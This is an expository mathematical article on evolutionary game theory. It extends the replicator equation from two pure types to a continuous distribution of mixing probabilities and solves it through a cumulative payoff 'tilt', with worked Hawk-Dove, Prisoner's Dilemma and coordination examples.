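# Mixed strategies as a continuum of types: replicator dynamics in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hawk-Dove and coordination games

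## The three games and the replicator equation for two pure types

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow fixed rules of behaviour, meet one another, and leave offspring in numbers that depend on how the meetings go. It grew out of biology in the 1970s, and economists and anthropologists have since taken it up. The smallest games have two players and two moves, with the same moves and payoffs available to both players. The textbook model of such a game divides the population into two types, one that always plays the first move and one that always plays the second, and tracks their shares with a single differential equation, the replicator equation.

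Individuals need not always make the same move. An animal might fight over food in three contests out of ten and give way in the rest, while its neighbour fights in eight. Suppose that each individual has its own probability of choosing the first move, and that its offspring inherit that probability. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, found that in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in coordination games, evolution still ends where the two-type model predicts. In the Hawk-Dove game, only the population average matches the prediction, and individuals can differ widely.

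### One payoff table, two numbers

Call the two moves action I and action II. Four numbers describe the game, each of them the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Opponent plays I | Opponent plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Play I** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Play II** | $c$ | $d$ |

The direction of evolution depends only on two differences. Action I earns $A = a - c$ more than action II against an opponent who plays I, and $B = b - d$ more against an opponent who plays II. Adding the same amount to both entries of a column raises everyone's payoff equally, so it favours neither action. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, uses this to simplify every table before analysing it.

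The signs of $A$ and $B$ sort the games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can keep quiet (cooperate) or confess and incriminate the other (defect). Let action I be Defect. With the usual payoffs, a defector gets 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector. Both $A$ and $B$ are positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other suspect does.

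In Hawk-Dove, two animals contest a prize worth $V$. A Hawk (action I) fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove (action II) gives way as soon as the other turns violent. When two Hawks meet, each wins half the time and otherwise suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by $C$, so each averages $(V - C)/2$. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves average $V/2$ each. When $C > V$, $A$ is negative and $B$ is positive, so the best action is the opposite of the opponent's. The biologist John Maynard Smith recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when hawks and doves were popular terms.

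A coordination game reverses the signs, so the best move is to match the opponent. In the example used here, players who both choose I get 2 each, those who both choose II get 1 each, and players who choose differently get 0.

| Game | Action I | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hawk-Dove ($C > V$) | Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ | 0 | $V/2$ | $(V-C)/2$ | $V/2$ |
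| Coordination | the better convention | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The remaining case, with both numbers negative, is the first one again with the names of the actions exchanged.

Small changes in payoff can move a game from one row to another. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, give a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Hawk-Dove game built from the same four payoffs, 0, 1, 3 and 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Swapping these two payoffs lowers $A$ from 1 to −1 and leaves $B$ at 2, which turns the game into Hawk-Dove. Hawk-Dove becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma if the prize outweighs the harm from injury, because $A$ is then positive and fighting is the better move against everybody.

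### Deriving the equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced what is now called the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each individual plays one action all its life, that its offspring play the same action, and that payoff is the rate of reproduction.

Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of I-players and II-players, and let $x_1 = n_1/(n_1 + n_2)$ be the share who play I. Individuals meet at random, so each opponent plays I with probability $x_1$. The two actions then earn on average

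$$\Pi_1 = a x_1 + b(1 - x_1), \qquad \Pi_2 = c x_1 + d(1 - x_1).$$

Each camp grows at its own payoff rate: $dn_1/dt = \Pi_1 n_1$ and $dn_2/dt = \Pi_2 n_2$. Differentiating the share $x_1$ gives

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(\Pi_1 - \bar\Pi), \qquad \bar\Pi = x_1\Pi_1 + (1 - x_1)\Pi_2.$$

An action spreads when it earns more than the population average $\bar\Pi$. Since $\Pi_1 - \bar\Pi = (1 - x_1)(\Pi_1 - \Pi_2)$, and since $\Pi_1 - \Pi_2 = A x_1 + B(1 - x_1)$, the equation becomes

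$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1(1 - x_1)\bigl(B + (A - B)x_1\bigr).$$

The last factor is the gain from action I, its payoff advantage over action II in the current population. The other two factors, $x_1$ and $1 - x_1$, are never negative, so the gain alone determines the direction of change. They make change slow when one action is rare and stop it when one action is absent, because copying cannot bring back an action that nobody plays.

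The derivation assumes an infinitely large, perfectly mixed population with no mutation. The equation does not require genetic inheritance, since Sigmund also derives it by assuming that people imitate those who do well.

### Where each game ends

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gain from defecting is $2 - x_1$, which always lies between 1 and 2. Defection therefore grows from any starting share above zero, and the population converges to all Defect. The ratio of defectors to cooperators grows at a rate equal to the gain, so it rises at least as fast as $e^t$, and a population that starts with 1 per cent defectors has a defecting majority after at most 4.6 units of time. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff, even though the average payoff, $3 - x_1 - x_1^2$, falls from 3 to 1 as the population goes from all Cooperate to all Defect.

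For Hawk-Dove the gain from playing Hawk is $(V - C x_1)/2$. It is positive while Hawks are scarce, negative once they are common, and zero at $x_1 = V/C$. From any mixed start the Hawk share moves to $V/C$ and stays there. The costlier the injury, the fewer the Hawks. This is an instance of a general formula: whenever $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs, the two actions pay the same at the balance point

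$$m^* = \frac{B}{B - A}.$$

The letter $m$ stands for the overall frequency of action I in the population. With two pure types, $m$ equals $x_1$.

In the coordination example the gain is $3x_1 - 1$, so the balance point is 1/3, which is unstable. If fewer than a third of the players start with action I, that action dies out and everybody ends with the convention that pays 1. If more than a third do, everybody ends with the one that pays 2. A population at exactly one third stays there unless disturbed, and any disturbance sends it to one end or the other.

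### Mixed strategies, Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

So far every individual has been a pure type. A mixed strategy is a probability $x$, between 0 and 1, of playing action I, and the two pure strategies are the cases $x = 1$ and $x = 0$. An individual with probability $x$ who meets an opponent with probability $y$ earns on average

$$E(x, y) = c y + d(1 - y) + x\bigl(B + (A - B)y\bigr).$$

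The first two terms are the payoff from action II. The last term is the gain from playing action I instead, multiplied by the fraction $x$ of the time it is played.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best reply to the other. In a single population, nobody can tell player one from player two, so the useful version is a strategy that is a best reply to itself: $E(x, x) \ge E(y, x)$ for every alternative $y$. By this test, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, $x = 1$. Hawk-Dove also has one, $x = V/C$, because against an opponent who plays Hawk with that probability the gain is zero, so every reply earns the same. The coordination example has three, at 0, 1/3 and 1.

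A best reply to itself can still be fragile. If an alternative does equally well against it, nothing in the definition keeps that alternative from spreading. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the stronger idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, when they asked why animals of one species so seldom fight to the death. The male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. An ESS is a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. Formally, $x$ is an ESS if for every other strategy $y$

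1. $E(x, x) > E(y, x)$, or
2. $E(x, x) = E(y, x)$ and $E(x, y) > E(y, y)$.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, explained the second line by writing out the payoffs in a mixed population. If a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population plays $y$, the residents earn $(1 - \varepsilon)E(x, x) + \varepsilon E(x, y)$ and the newcomers earn $(1 - \varepsilon)E(y, x) + \varepsilon E(y, y)$. For small $\varepsilon$, the first terms determine which type earns more, unless they are equal, in which case the payoffs from meeting newcomers determine it.

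The tie always occurs at the balance point, so the second line is the one that counts there. Putting $x = m^*$ into the formula for $E$ gives

$$E(m^*, y) - E(y, y) = (m^* - y)\bigl(B + (A - B)y\bigr) = (B - A)(m^* - y)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so the result depends on the sign of $B - A$. In Hawk-Dove $B - A = C/2 > 0$, so the balance strategy earns more against any alternative than that alternative earns against itself. Playing Hawk with probability $V/C$ is therefore the only ESS. The resident does better than a newcomer who fights more often because it gives way more, and better than one who fights less often because it fights more.

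In the coordination example $B - A = -3$, and the interior equilibrium is not an ESS. A newcomer that always plays I earns 2/3 against the residents, the same as they earn among themselves. Against a newcomer, another newcomer earns 2 and a resident earns only 2/3, so the newcomers spread. Both pure conventions are ESSs, including the worse one.

The ESS test and the replicator equation agree on all of this, as the slope of the equation's right-hand side shows. The slope is $B$ at $x_1 = 0$, $-A$ at $x_1 = 1$, and $(A - B)m^*(1 - m^*)$ at the balance point. A negative slope means that the population returns after a small disturbance, so these points are stable when $B < 0$, $A > 0$ and $B > A$, respectively. The definition of an ESS gives the same three conditions. Taylor and Jonker noted this agreement for games with two pure strategies and showed that it can fail with three, by constructing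 a game whose interior rest point is dynamically stable but not an ESS.

### Which convention has the larger basin

When two conventions are both stable, the risk-dominant one, as Sigmund defines it, is the action that has the higher payoff when half the population plays each. At that point the gain is $(A + B)/2$, so action I is risk-dominant when $A > -B$, or equivalently when the threshold $m^*$ is below one half. The risk-dominant convention therefore has the larger basin of attraction, the range of starting populations that lead to it.

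In the main example, action I is both risk-dominant and better for everyone, with a threshold of 1/3. An action can be better for everyone without being risk-dominant. Sigmund gives a game with $a = 2$, $b = -100$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, where everyone would again prefer that all play I, but a I-player who meets a II-player gets $-100$. The threshold is 101/103, so more than 98 per cent of the population must already play I before it can spread.

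In another of Sigmund's examples, two players can each give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 to themselves, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma if they meet once. Suppose instead that they meet for $n$ rounds on average, and that each player either always defects or plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Let Tit for Tat be action I. Then $a = 10n$, $b = -5$, $c = 15$ and $d = 0$, so $A = 10n - 15$ and $B = -5$, and for $n$ above 3/2 the game is a coordination game with threshold $1/(2n - 2)$. With ten rounds, Tit for Tat takes over if its initial share is above about 6 per cent.

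### What a Hawk share of V/C can consist of

The ESS of Hawk-Dove is a mixed strategy, the probability that an individual fights. The rest point of the replicator equation is a frequency, the share of a population that always fights. Both equal $V/C$, and they are easy to confuse. According to Roca and colleagues, Maynard Smith deliberately reinterpreted mixed strategies as population frequencies, which removed the need for players who reason.

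When $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, the balance point is one half, and different populations can be at it. Half the animals could be pure Hawks and half pure Doves, every animal could toss a fair coin before each contest, or half could fight a quarter of the time and the other half three quarters of the time. In all three populations, a random opponent fights with probability 1/2, so every individual earns 1/2 per contest, whatever its own $x$. Biologists call the population of coin-tossers monomorphic, because all its members have the same $x$, and the other two polymorphic.

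Early researchers accepted this. Maynard Smith and Price concluded, about a related contest of endurance, that a stable population could be either kind. Taylor and Jonker set out both readings and said their mathematics did not distinguish them. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, still describe deterministic theory, which leaves out chance events, in the same way.

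Two populations with the same payoffs can still change at different rates. Keep $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, and suppose animals play Hawk a quarter of the time on average, so that playing Hawk more often would raise an animal's payoff. If a quarter of the animals are pure Hawks and the rest are pure Doves, the Hawks outbreed the Doves and their share rises at a rate of 3/32. If instead every animal plays Hawk with probability 1/4, all have the same $x$, so selection has no variation to act on and the population does not change. The two-type equation covers only the first case. To cover both, we need an equation that tracks the share of animals at every mixing probability from 0 to 1.

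## Replacing two pure types with every mixing probability

In the extended model an individual's type is its mixing probability $x$, which its offspring inherit. A population may contain any values of $x$ from 0 to 1, in any proportions.

### The payoff of one type against another

Suppose an individual of type $x$ meets one of type $y$, and the two choose independently. Both play I with probability $xy$, only the first plays I with probability $x(1-y)$, and so on. Weighting the four payoffs in the table by these probabilities gives

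$$E(x, y) = xy\,a + x(1-y)\,b + (1-x)y\,c + (1-x)(1-y)\,d.$$

Collecting the terms in $x$ gives the shorter formula used for the ESS test, $cy + d(1-y) + x(B + (A-B)y)$. This function is bilinear, meaning it is a straight line in $x$ when $y$ is fixed and a straight line in $y$ when $x$ is fixed.

In Hawk-Dove with $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, the payoffs are $a = -1$, $b = 2$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$. When an animal that fights three quarters of the time meets one that fights a quarter of the time, the first earns 9/8 on average and the second earns 1/8.

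These figures are averages, which can be understood in two ways. An animal may randomise in each contest, so that its payoff from any one contest is −1, 0, 1 or 2 and only its long-run average is 9/8. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok instead suppose that two players who meet would play each other a great many times. By the law of large numbers, their average payoffs would be almost certain, so they settle for $E(x, y)$ at once without playing. Their payoffs then don't depend on chance, and $x$ works more like a fixed degree of aggressiveness than a probability.

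In a very large population both readings lead to the same equation, but the four-term payoff follows from the rules of probability only if players truly randomise. If $x$ is instead the degree of some graded behaviour, the formula is merely a convenient way to interpolate between the four corners of the table, and a payoff that curves with $x$ could be just as reasonable.

### Why only the mean matters

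An individual of type $x$ meets opponents of many types. Because $E(x, y)$ is a straight line in $y$, its average over all opponents equals its value at the average opponent. Write $m$ for the mean of $x$ over the population, which is also the overall frequency of action I. Then type $x$ earns

$$\Pi(x) = E(x, m) = cm + d(1-m) + x\bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr).$$

No other feature of the population enters.

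The payoff is also a straight line in $x$, so the population's average payoff $\bar\Pi$ is the payoff of a type that sits exactly at the mean, $E(m, m)$. Subtracting this from $\Pi(x)$ cancels the terms without $x$ and leaves

$$\Pi(x) - \bar\Pi = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)(x - m).$$

The factor in the large brackets is the gain from action I, which also appears in the two-type equation and is the same for everybody. The other factor is the difference between the individual's $x$ and the mean. If action I currently has the higher payoff, individuals who use it more than average get an above-average payoff, and their advantage is proportional to how much more they use it.

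A type strictly between the smallest and the largest $x$ in the population therefore never has the highest payoff on its own. The largest $x$ earns most when the gain is positive, the smallest earns most when it is negative, and all types earn the same when it is zero. In a Hawk-Dove population where some animals fight more often than the balance strategy $V/C$ and others less often, an animal that plays $V/C$ never earns more than all the others, although $V/C$ is the game's only ESS.

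### From a list of types to a distribution

The replicator equation needs no new idea. As in the two-type derivation, each type multiplies at a rate equal to its payoff, so its share of the population grows at the rate $\Pi(x) - \bar\Pi$. Suppose first that only finitely many values of $x$ occur, and let $P(x)$ be the share of individuals with each value. Then

$$\frac{dP(x)}{dt} = P(x)\bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)(x - m), \qquad m = \sum_x x\,P(x).$$

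Every type on the list has its own such equation, and the types affect one another only through $m$. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the version for games with any number of actions. If the list contains only 0 and 1, then $P(1) = m$, and the equation for $x = 1$ becomes the two-type replicator equation.

Nunn and colleagues study three types in Hawk-Dove: pure Doves, pure Hawks and animals that play the balance strategy. With $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, these types play Hawk with probability 0, 1 and 1/2. Suppose 60 per cent of the animals are Doves, 30 per cent are balance players and 10 per cent are Hawks. The mean probability of playing Hawk is then $m = 1/4$, and the gain from playing Hawk rather than Dove is $1 - 2m = 1/2$. Doves are 1/4 below the mean, so their share shrinks at a relative rate of 1/8. The balance players' share grows at 1/8 and the Hawks' at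 3/8. The Doves lose 7.5 percentage points per unit of time, and the other two types gain 3.75 points each.

To allow every mixing probability at once, replace the list by a density $P(x, t)$, a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 with total area 1. The share of individuals whose $x$ lies between 0.2 and 0.3, for instance, is the area under the curve between those points. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok make the step from the finite equations by turning the index of the list into a continuous variable, the payoff table into a payoff function and the sums into integrals. Without mutation, the result is

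$$\frac{\partial P(x,t)}{\partial t} = P(x,t)\bigl(B + (A-B)m(t)\bigr)\bigl(x - m(t)\bigr), \qquad m(t) = \int_0^1 x\,P(x,t)\,dx.$$

The total area stays at 1, because deviations from the mean average to zero. At any moment the curve rises on one side of the mean and falls on the other. As with two types, selection cannot introduce an absent type, so a density of zero stays zero.

Boccabella, Natalini and Pareschi (2010), in *On a continuous mixed strategies model for evolutionary game theory*, prove that any continuous starting density has exactly one solution, which exists for all later times. They first prove this for a short time, then show that the peak of the density can grow by at most a factor $e^{(|B| + |A-B|)t}$. The density therefore cannot become infinite in finite time, which is the only way the solution could cease to exist.

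Some populations can't be described by either a list of types or a smooth curve. Suppose 30 per cent of the animals are pure Doves and the others are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The Doves form a spike at zero, which no ordinary density can represent. Akin, in *Exponential Families and Game Dynamics*, thought such mixtures realistic, because mutation that slightly alters a mixing probability would spread out the mixed types and might leave concentrations only at the pure ones. The general equation, which allows any probability measure over types, tracks groups of individuals instead of single values of $x$. For any set of mixing probabilities, the share of the population whose types lie in that set changes at a rate equal to the share multiplied by the difference between those individuals' average payoff and the population's. This rule gives the equation for a list when applied to a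 single value of $x$, and the equation for a density when applied to narrow intervals.

Oechssler and Riedel (1998) showed in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces* that the general rule has a unique solution from every starting population as long as payoffs are bounded. Payoffs are bounded here because $E(x, y)$ always lies between the smallest and largest of the four entries in the table.

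### What the model assumes

The equation keeps the three assumptions of the two-type model and adds a fourth, about payoffs.

Individuals meet at random. If aggressive animals met one another more often than by chance, average opponents would differ between types, and a single $m$ would no longer describe the average opponent of every type.

The population is infinite, so shares change smoothly and random effects average out. *Scaling limits for Moran processes on metric strategy spaces* (2026) examines how far this is justified. It starts with a Moran process, in which individuals in a finite population each hold a mixed strategy and reproduce and die at random. The equation for the large-population limit contains the replicator term for selection and a separate term for genetic drift, the random fluctuation of shares. The equation above keeps only the selection term.

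Offspring copy their parent's $x$ exactly. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok relax this by adding a mutation term to the equation.

Payoff is linear in $x$. Everything in the factorisation rests on this, and payoffs that bend with $x$ can change the outcome.

### How fast the mean moves

Multiply the replicator equation by $x$ and integrate. The left side becomes the rate of change of the mean, and the gain comes out of the integral because it does not depend on $x$:

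$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)\int_0^1 x(x - m)P(x,t)\,dx = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

The integral equals the variance because $x(x-m)$ and $(x-m)^2$ differ by $m(x-m)$, which averages to zero. The sign of the gain determines which way the mean moves, and the variance determines how quickly it responds.

For pure types the variance is $m(1-m)$, the familiar variance of a yes-or-no variable, and the equation becomes the two-type replicator equation. This is also the largest variance any population with that mean can have. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of $x^2$ is at most $m$, and

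$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \overline{x^2} - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

Equality holds only if $x^2 = x$ for everyone, meaning everyone is a pure type. So at any given mean, a population that includes mixed types moves in the same direction as the two-type model predicts, but more slowly. The following four populations all have a mean of 1/4 in Hawk-Dove with $V = 2$ and $C = 4$, so the gain from playing Hawk is 1/2 in each.

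| Population | Variance of $x$ | Rate of change of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has $x = 1/4$ | 0 | 0 |
| Half have $x = 0$, half have $x = 1/2$ | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 60% have $x = 0$, 30% have $x = 1/2$, 10% have $x = 1$ | 0.1125 | 0.056 |
| 75% have $x = 0$, 25% have $x = 1$ | 0.1875 | 0.094 |

If the types are spread evenly over the whole interval, the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12. Two pure types with the same mean have a variance of 1/4, so under the even spread the mean initially changes a third as fast as it does with two types.

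Boccabella and colleagues use this inequality to show that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and on either side of the threshold in a coordination game, the mean of the mixed population never gets ahead of the two-type curve that starts from the same mean. The two-type population moves at least as fast when the two means are equal, but at a given time late in the process the mixed population can be faster, because the two-type population has almost reached its end state and has little variance left.

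The gain is still zero at $m^*$, so the mean has the same interior balance point as in the two-type model. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, checked that this point also has the same stability if the population starts with some variation. The mean cannot leave the range of types present, so a Hawk-Dove population made up of types 0 and 0.2 will never reach a mean of 1/2, no matter how much fighting more would raise an individual's payoff.

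### Why the mean equation is not enough

The mean equation is a special case of a result that George Price published in 1970, before he introduced the ESS with Maynard Smith. Price's equation applies to any inherited trait. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average of the trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with fitness, a measure of how strongly the two vary together. Here the trait is $x$ and fitness is the payoff $\Pi(x)$, a straight line whose slope is the gain from action I. The covariance is therefore the slope times the variance of $x$, which is how Karev derives the mean equation.

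Price's equation is true at every moment, but it does not predict the future by itself. The two-type equation can be solved because its variance, $m(1-m)$, is a function of the mean. In general the variance is a separate quantity that changes as selection proceeds. The same calculation that produced the mean equation gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{dt} = \bigl(B + (A-B)m\bigr)\,\overline{(x-m)^3}.$$

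The average of $(x-m)^3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. Its rate of change involves the average of $(x-m)^4$, and so on without end. Karev calls this the problem of dynamical insufficiency.

One population in the table has half its animals at $x = 0$ and half at $x = 1/2$. Suppose another is a quarter pure Doves, two thirds animals with $x = 1/4$ and a twelfth pure Hawks. Both have mean 1/4 and variance 1/16, so both means initially rise at a rate of 1/32. The half-and-half population is symmetric about its mean, so its variance is momentarily constant. In the other, the few Hawks are far above the mean and multiply fast, so the variance initially grows at a rate of 1/64. The two means therefore soon separate, and no equation in $m$ alone, or in $m$ and the variance, can predict by how much.

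### Who developed the model

According to Akin, W. G. S. Hines was the first to derive an equation for the mean strategy of a population of randomisers, around 1980. The equation was awkward to use because it depended on the covariance, and through it on ever higher moments. Hines nevertheless proved that an equilibrium mean is stable against every mixed-strategy disturbance exactly when it is an ESS. This equivalence fails for the pure-type replicator equation in games with three or more actions, as Taylor and Jonker's counterexample had shown.

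Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician, reinterpreted Hines's work in 1981 by writing the equation for the whole distribution instead of its mean. A distribution over an interval has infinitely many degrees of freedom, but Akin showed in 1982 that the starting distribution confines the population to a family whose dimension is at most the number of actions minus one. With two actions, the family has a single dimension, so the starting distribution and the current mean together determine the whole distribution.

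In the early 1990s Ross Cressman extended the stability result. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, he showed that a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is what they call strongly stable, a condition on the average strategy of populations of several mixed types. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok also credit Cressman with proving that the equation without mutation has a unique solution. In 2005 they added mutation and worked through the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hawk-Dove and coordination games one by one. Boccabella and colleagues supplied the existence proof for densities described above, along with numerical methods that they also applied to Rock-Scissors-Paper.

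*Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics* (Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, 2024) covers more general games, in which the players have different roles and strategies need not be numbers. It also gives conditions under which a finite system of equations approximates the infinite one, an approximation that computer simulations of the model rely on.

Karev's 2018 paper returns to two-action games and avoids the infinite chain of moment equations by tracking one auxiliary variable. The variable's value at any time determines the entire distribution, from which the mean and variance can be calculated.

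## The exact solution and what the starting population decides

A single number, the tilt $s$, is enough to track a whole population of mixed strategies. The tilt is the payoff advantage of action I over action II, added up over time. It starts at zero, rises while action I has the higher payoff, and falls while action I has the lower one. At any moment the population is the starting distribution multiplied by $e^{sx}$, where $x$ is the probability of playing action I, and rescaled to total 1.

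### From the replicator equation to one unknown

Write $P_0(x)$ for the starting distribution. Dividing the replicator equation by $P(x,t)$ turns its left side into the derivative of a logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(x,t)}{\partial t} = \bigl(B + (A-B)m(t)\bigr)\bigl(x - m(t)\bigr).$$

The first factor on the right is the gain, which varies with time but not with $x$. The tilt is its running total:

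$$s(t) = \int_0^t \bigl(B + (A-B)m(t')\bigr)\,dt', \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = B + (A-B)m.$$

Now hold $x$ fixed and integrate from 0 to $t$:

$$\ln P(x,t) - \ln P_0(x) = s(t)\,x - K(t), \qquad K(t) = \int_0^t m(t')\,\frac{ds}{dt'}\,dt'.$$

The term $K(t)$ is the same for every type, so it only rescales the distribution. Its value follows from the requirement that the shares total 1:

$$e^{K(t)} = \int_0^1 P_0(x)\,e^{sx}\,dx = M(s).$$

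Statisticians call $M(s)$ the moment generating function of the starting distribution. It is the average of $e^{sx}$ over the starting population. The solution is therefore

$$P(x,t) = \frac{P_0(x)\,e^{s(t)x}}{M(s(t))}.$$

Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok solve the equation in this way. The formula is not yet a forecast, because the tilt depends on the past values of the mean, which are also unknown. But the mean is itself a function of the tilt:

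$$m(s) = \frac{\int_0^1 x\,P_0(x)\,e^{sx}\,dx}{M(s)} = \frac{M'(s)}{M(s)} = \frac{d}{ds}\ln M(s).$$

Substituting this into the equation for $ds/dt$ leaves one ordinary differential equation in one unknown, which Karev wrote down and solved for several games:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = B + (A-B)\,m(s), \qquad s(0) = 0.$$

The function $m(s)$ comes from the starting population alone, and $A$ and $B$ come from the game. The problem began with one unknown share for every mixing probability between 0 and 1. It no longer needs an infinite chain of equations for the mean, the variance and the higher moments, because all of them can be computed from $M(s)$. For example, the second derivative of $\ln M$ is the variance of $x$ at tilt $s$, so the chain rule gives $dm/dt = \mathrm{Var}(x)\,ds/dt$, which is the equation for the mean.

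If everyone is a pure type and a share $p$ starts with action I, then $M(s) = 1 - p + pe^s$ and

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + s.$$

The tilt is then the change in the logarithm of the ratio of I-players to II-players, and the formula is the solution of the two-type equation.

Karev derives the same distribution by tracking the number of individuals of each type instead of their shares, which also gives the population size. An individual's payoff is the payoff of action II plus $x$ times the gain (which may be negative). The first term is the same for every type, so it multiplies all their numbers by the same factor. The second term multiplies the total population by $M(s)$.

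### A population that starts evenly spread

Suppose that every mixing probability is equally common at the start, so $P_0(x) = 1$. Then

$$M(s) = \int_0^1 e^{sx}\,dx = \frac{e^s - 1}{s}, \qquad m(s) = \frac{1}{1 - e^{-s}} - \frac{1}{s},$$

with $m(0) = 1/2$ as the limiting value.

| Tilt $s$ | Mean $m(s)$ | Variance of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| −5 | 0.193 | 0.033 |
| −2 | 0.343 | 0.069 |
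| −1 | 0.418 | 0.079 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

For large $s$ the mean is close to $1 - 1/s$, so the tilt must be large to bring the mean near 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $A = 1$ and $B = 2$, the equation is $ds/dt = 2 - m(s)$. The tilt reaches $s = 10$, where the mean is 0.9, after about 8.2 units of time.

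The table holds for every game with this starting population. If a Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game both start from the even spread, their distributions are identical whenever both means are 0.657. The payoffs determine only the direction and speed of $s$ and where it stops. Akin found a family of reachable distributions for games with any number of actions, and that family does not depend on the payoffs either.

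Some distributions keep their form under tilting. The uniform distribution becomes an exponential curve cut off at 0 and 1, and further tilting changes only its steepness. A bell curve cut off at 0 and 1 stays a bell curve. Its peak moves by $s$ times the variance of the uncut curve, and its width parameter stays the same because multiplying by $e^{sx}$ does not change the squared term in the exponent.

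### The straight line

Rearranging the solution gives

$$\ln\frac{P(x,t)}{P_0(x)} = s\,x - \ln M(s).$$

At every moment and in every game, the logarithm of the ratio of each type's current share to its starting share, plotted against $x$, is a straight line with slope $s$. With the even start and $s = 2$, the line crosses zero at $x = 0.58$, so types above that value are more common than at the start and types below it are rarer.

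Any two types are enough to fix the line, so they also fix the share of every other type. For three types $x_1 < x_2 < x_3$ with shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the quantity

$$(x_3 - x_2)\ln p_1 + (x_2 - x_1)\ln p_3 - (x_3 - x_1)\ln p_2$$

never changes. Nunn and colleagues use a multiple of it to calculate where selection returns a population after chance events have disturbed it.

In a population of pure Doves, pure Hawks and balance players, who fight half the time, the constant quantity amounts to the Dove share times the Hawk share, divided by the square of the balance players' share. We can use it to find the final population without solving a differential equation. The earlier Hawk-Dove population with $V = 2$ and $C = 4$ started with 60 per cent Doves, 30 per cent balance players and 10 per cent Hawks, so the constant is $0.6 \times 0.1 / 0.3^2 = 2/3$. At the end the mean probability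 of fighting is 1/2, so Doves and Hawks must be equally common. The only such population with a constant of 2/3 has 31 per cent Doves, 31 per cent Hawks and 38 per cent balance players. The ratio of Hawks to Doves has risen sixfold, from 1/6 to 1, so the final tilt is $\ln 6$, or 1.79.

### Types that are absent, and types that cannot die out

The factor $e^{sx}/M(s)$ is positive and finite whenever $s$ is finite. A type with no share at the start therefore never appears, and a type with a positive share at the start never disappears in finite time.

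Bomze (1991), in *Cross entropy minimization in uninvadable states of complex populations*, gave this a numerical form that covers a much wider class of games. If no type's payoff ever differs from the population average by more than $\gamma$, each type's current share divided by its starting share lies between $e^{-\gamma t}$ and $e^{\gamma t}$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $\gamma = 2$ is large enough, so after 10 units of time even the pure cooperators keep at least two billionths of their starting share. In a population of a million, that lower bound is far less than one individual. Types are guaranteed to survive only because the model assumes an infinite population, and real populations would lose such types.

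### How the support limits selection

The support is the set of mixing probabilities present in the population, and $b$ is its highest value. As the tilt $s$ grows without limit, the whole population concentrates at $b$. To prove this, we compare the individuals more than a small distance $\varepsilon$ below $b$ with those within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. The second group starts with a positive share $q$ because $b$ is the top of the support. Before the common rescaling, tilting multiplies the first group by at most $e^{s(b-\varepsilon)}$ and the second by at least $e^{s(b-\varepsilon/2)}$. The ratio of the first group to the second is therefore at most $e^{-s\varepsilon/2}/q$, which shrinks to zero. Similarly, as $s$ goes to minus infinity, the population concentrates at the lowest value in the support. Akin's proof for many actions uses the same comparison.

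Karev assumes that both pure types are present at the start, so the lowest and highest initial probabilities of playing a given strategy are always 0 and 1. Without this assumption, selection cannot move the population beyond the most extreme initial types. If people in a Prisoner's Dilemma start with defection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6, they all end up defecting with probability 0.6.

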